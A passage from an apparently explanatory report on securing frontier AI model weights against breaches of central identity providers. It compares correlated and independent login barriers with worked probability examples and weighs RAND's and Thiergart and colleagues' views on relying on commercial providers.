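An attacker who breaches the provider may still fail to reach the weights. Suppose five developers use the provider, an attacker with staff logins has a 20% chance of getting past the remaining barriers at each one, and those barriers fail independently. If the provider has a 2% chance of being breached in a year, the chance that all five developers lose their weights that year is only about 0.0006%. If the barriers accept the provider's logins and fail with it, the chance rises to 2%. In this example, the independence of the inner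 barriers affects the worst-case risk far more than any plausible improvement in the provider's own security.

### The arguments for and against a central provider

RAND favours established providers for companies at the lower security levels. It argues that a company that builds its own login system at that stage "is more likely to introduce unintended vulnerabilities than fix known ones", and that small and medium-sized organizations are probably better off with large, trusted platforms. The contrast between Microsoft's quick fix in 2025 and the Apereo CAS break-ins in 2026 supports this.

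Frontier developers are not small, and they have more dangerous enemies than most companies. RAND thinks more custom work is justified from SL3 upward, "built on well-established infrastructure". A developer would therefore add its own protections to a commercial provider's service instead of writing a replacement. OpenAI has gone somewhat further with its customer logins by hosting Ory's open-source software itself, but it still built on existing software.

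Thiergart and colleagues provide the clearest case against relying on a central provider. They don't criticize Okta or Microsoft, but the isolated network they describe would leave no role for a cloud login service near the weights. A developer might want such isolation because better settings could not have protected any customer from the flaw Mollema found.

These positions mostly concern different systems, so they conflict less than they seem to. RAND's argument is convincing for email, payroll and the hundreds of other applications a developer uses. It is much weaker for the few systems that can copy weights, because a developer can afford specialists for those and one mistake by an outside company could be irreversible.

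A developer can keep its identity provider without relying on it alone. For encrypted links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Logins could be protected in the same way if the developer added its own key check to the provider's. If the provider has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year and the key check has a 10% chance, the chance that an attacker defeats both is 0.2%, assuming the two fail independently.

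If staff can get in through either system, for example because one is a backup, the attacker needs to defeat only the weaker one, and the combined risk rises to almost 12%. The same happens if the help desk can reset an employee's access to both systems after one phone call.
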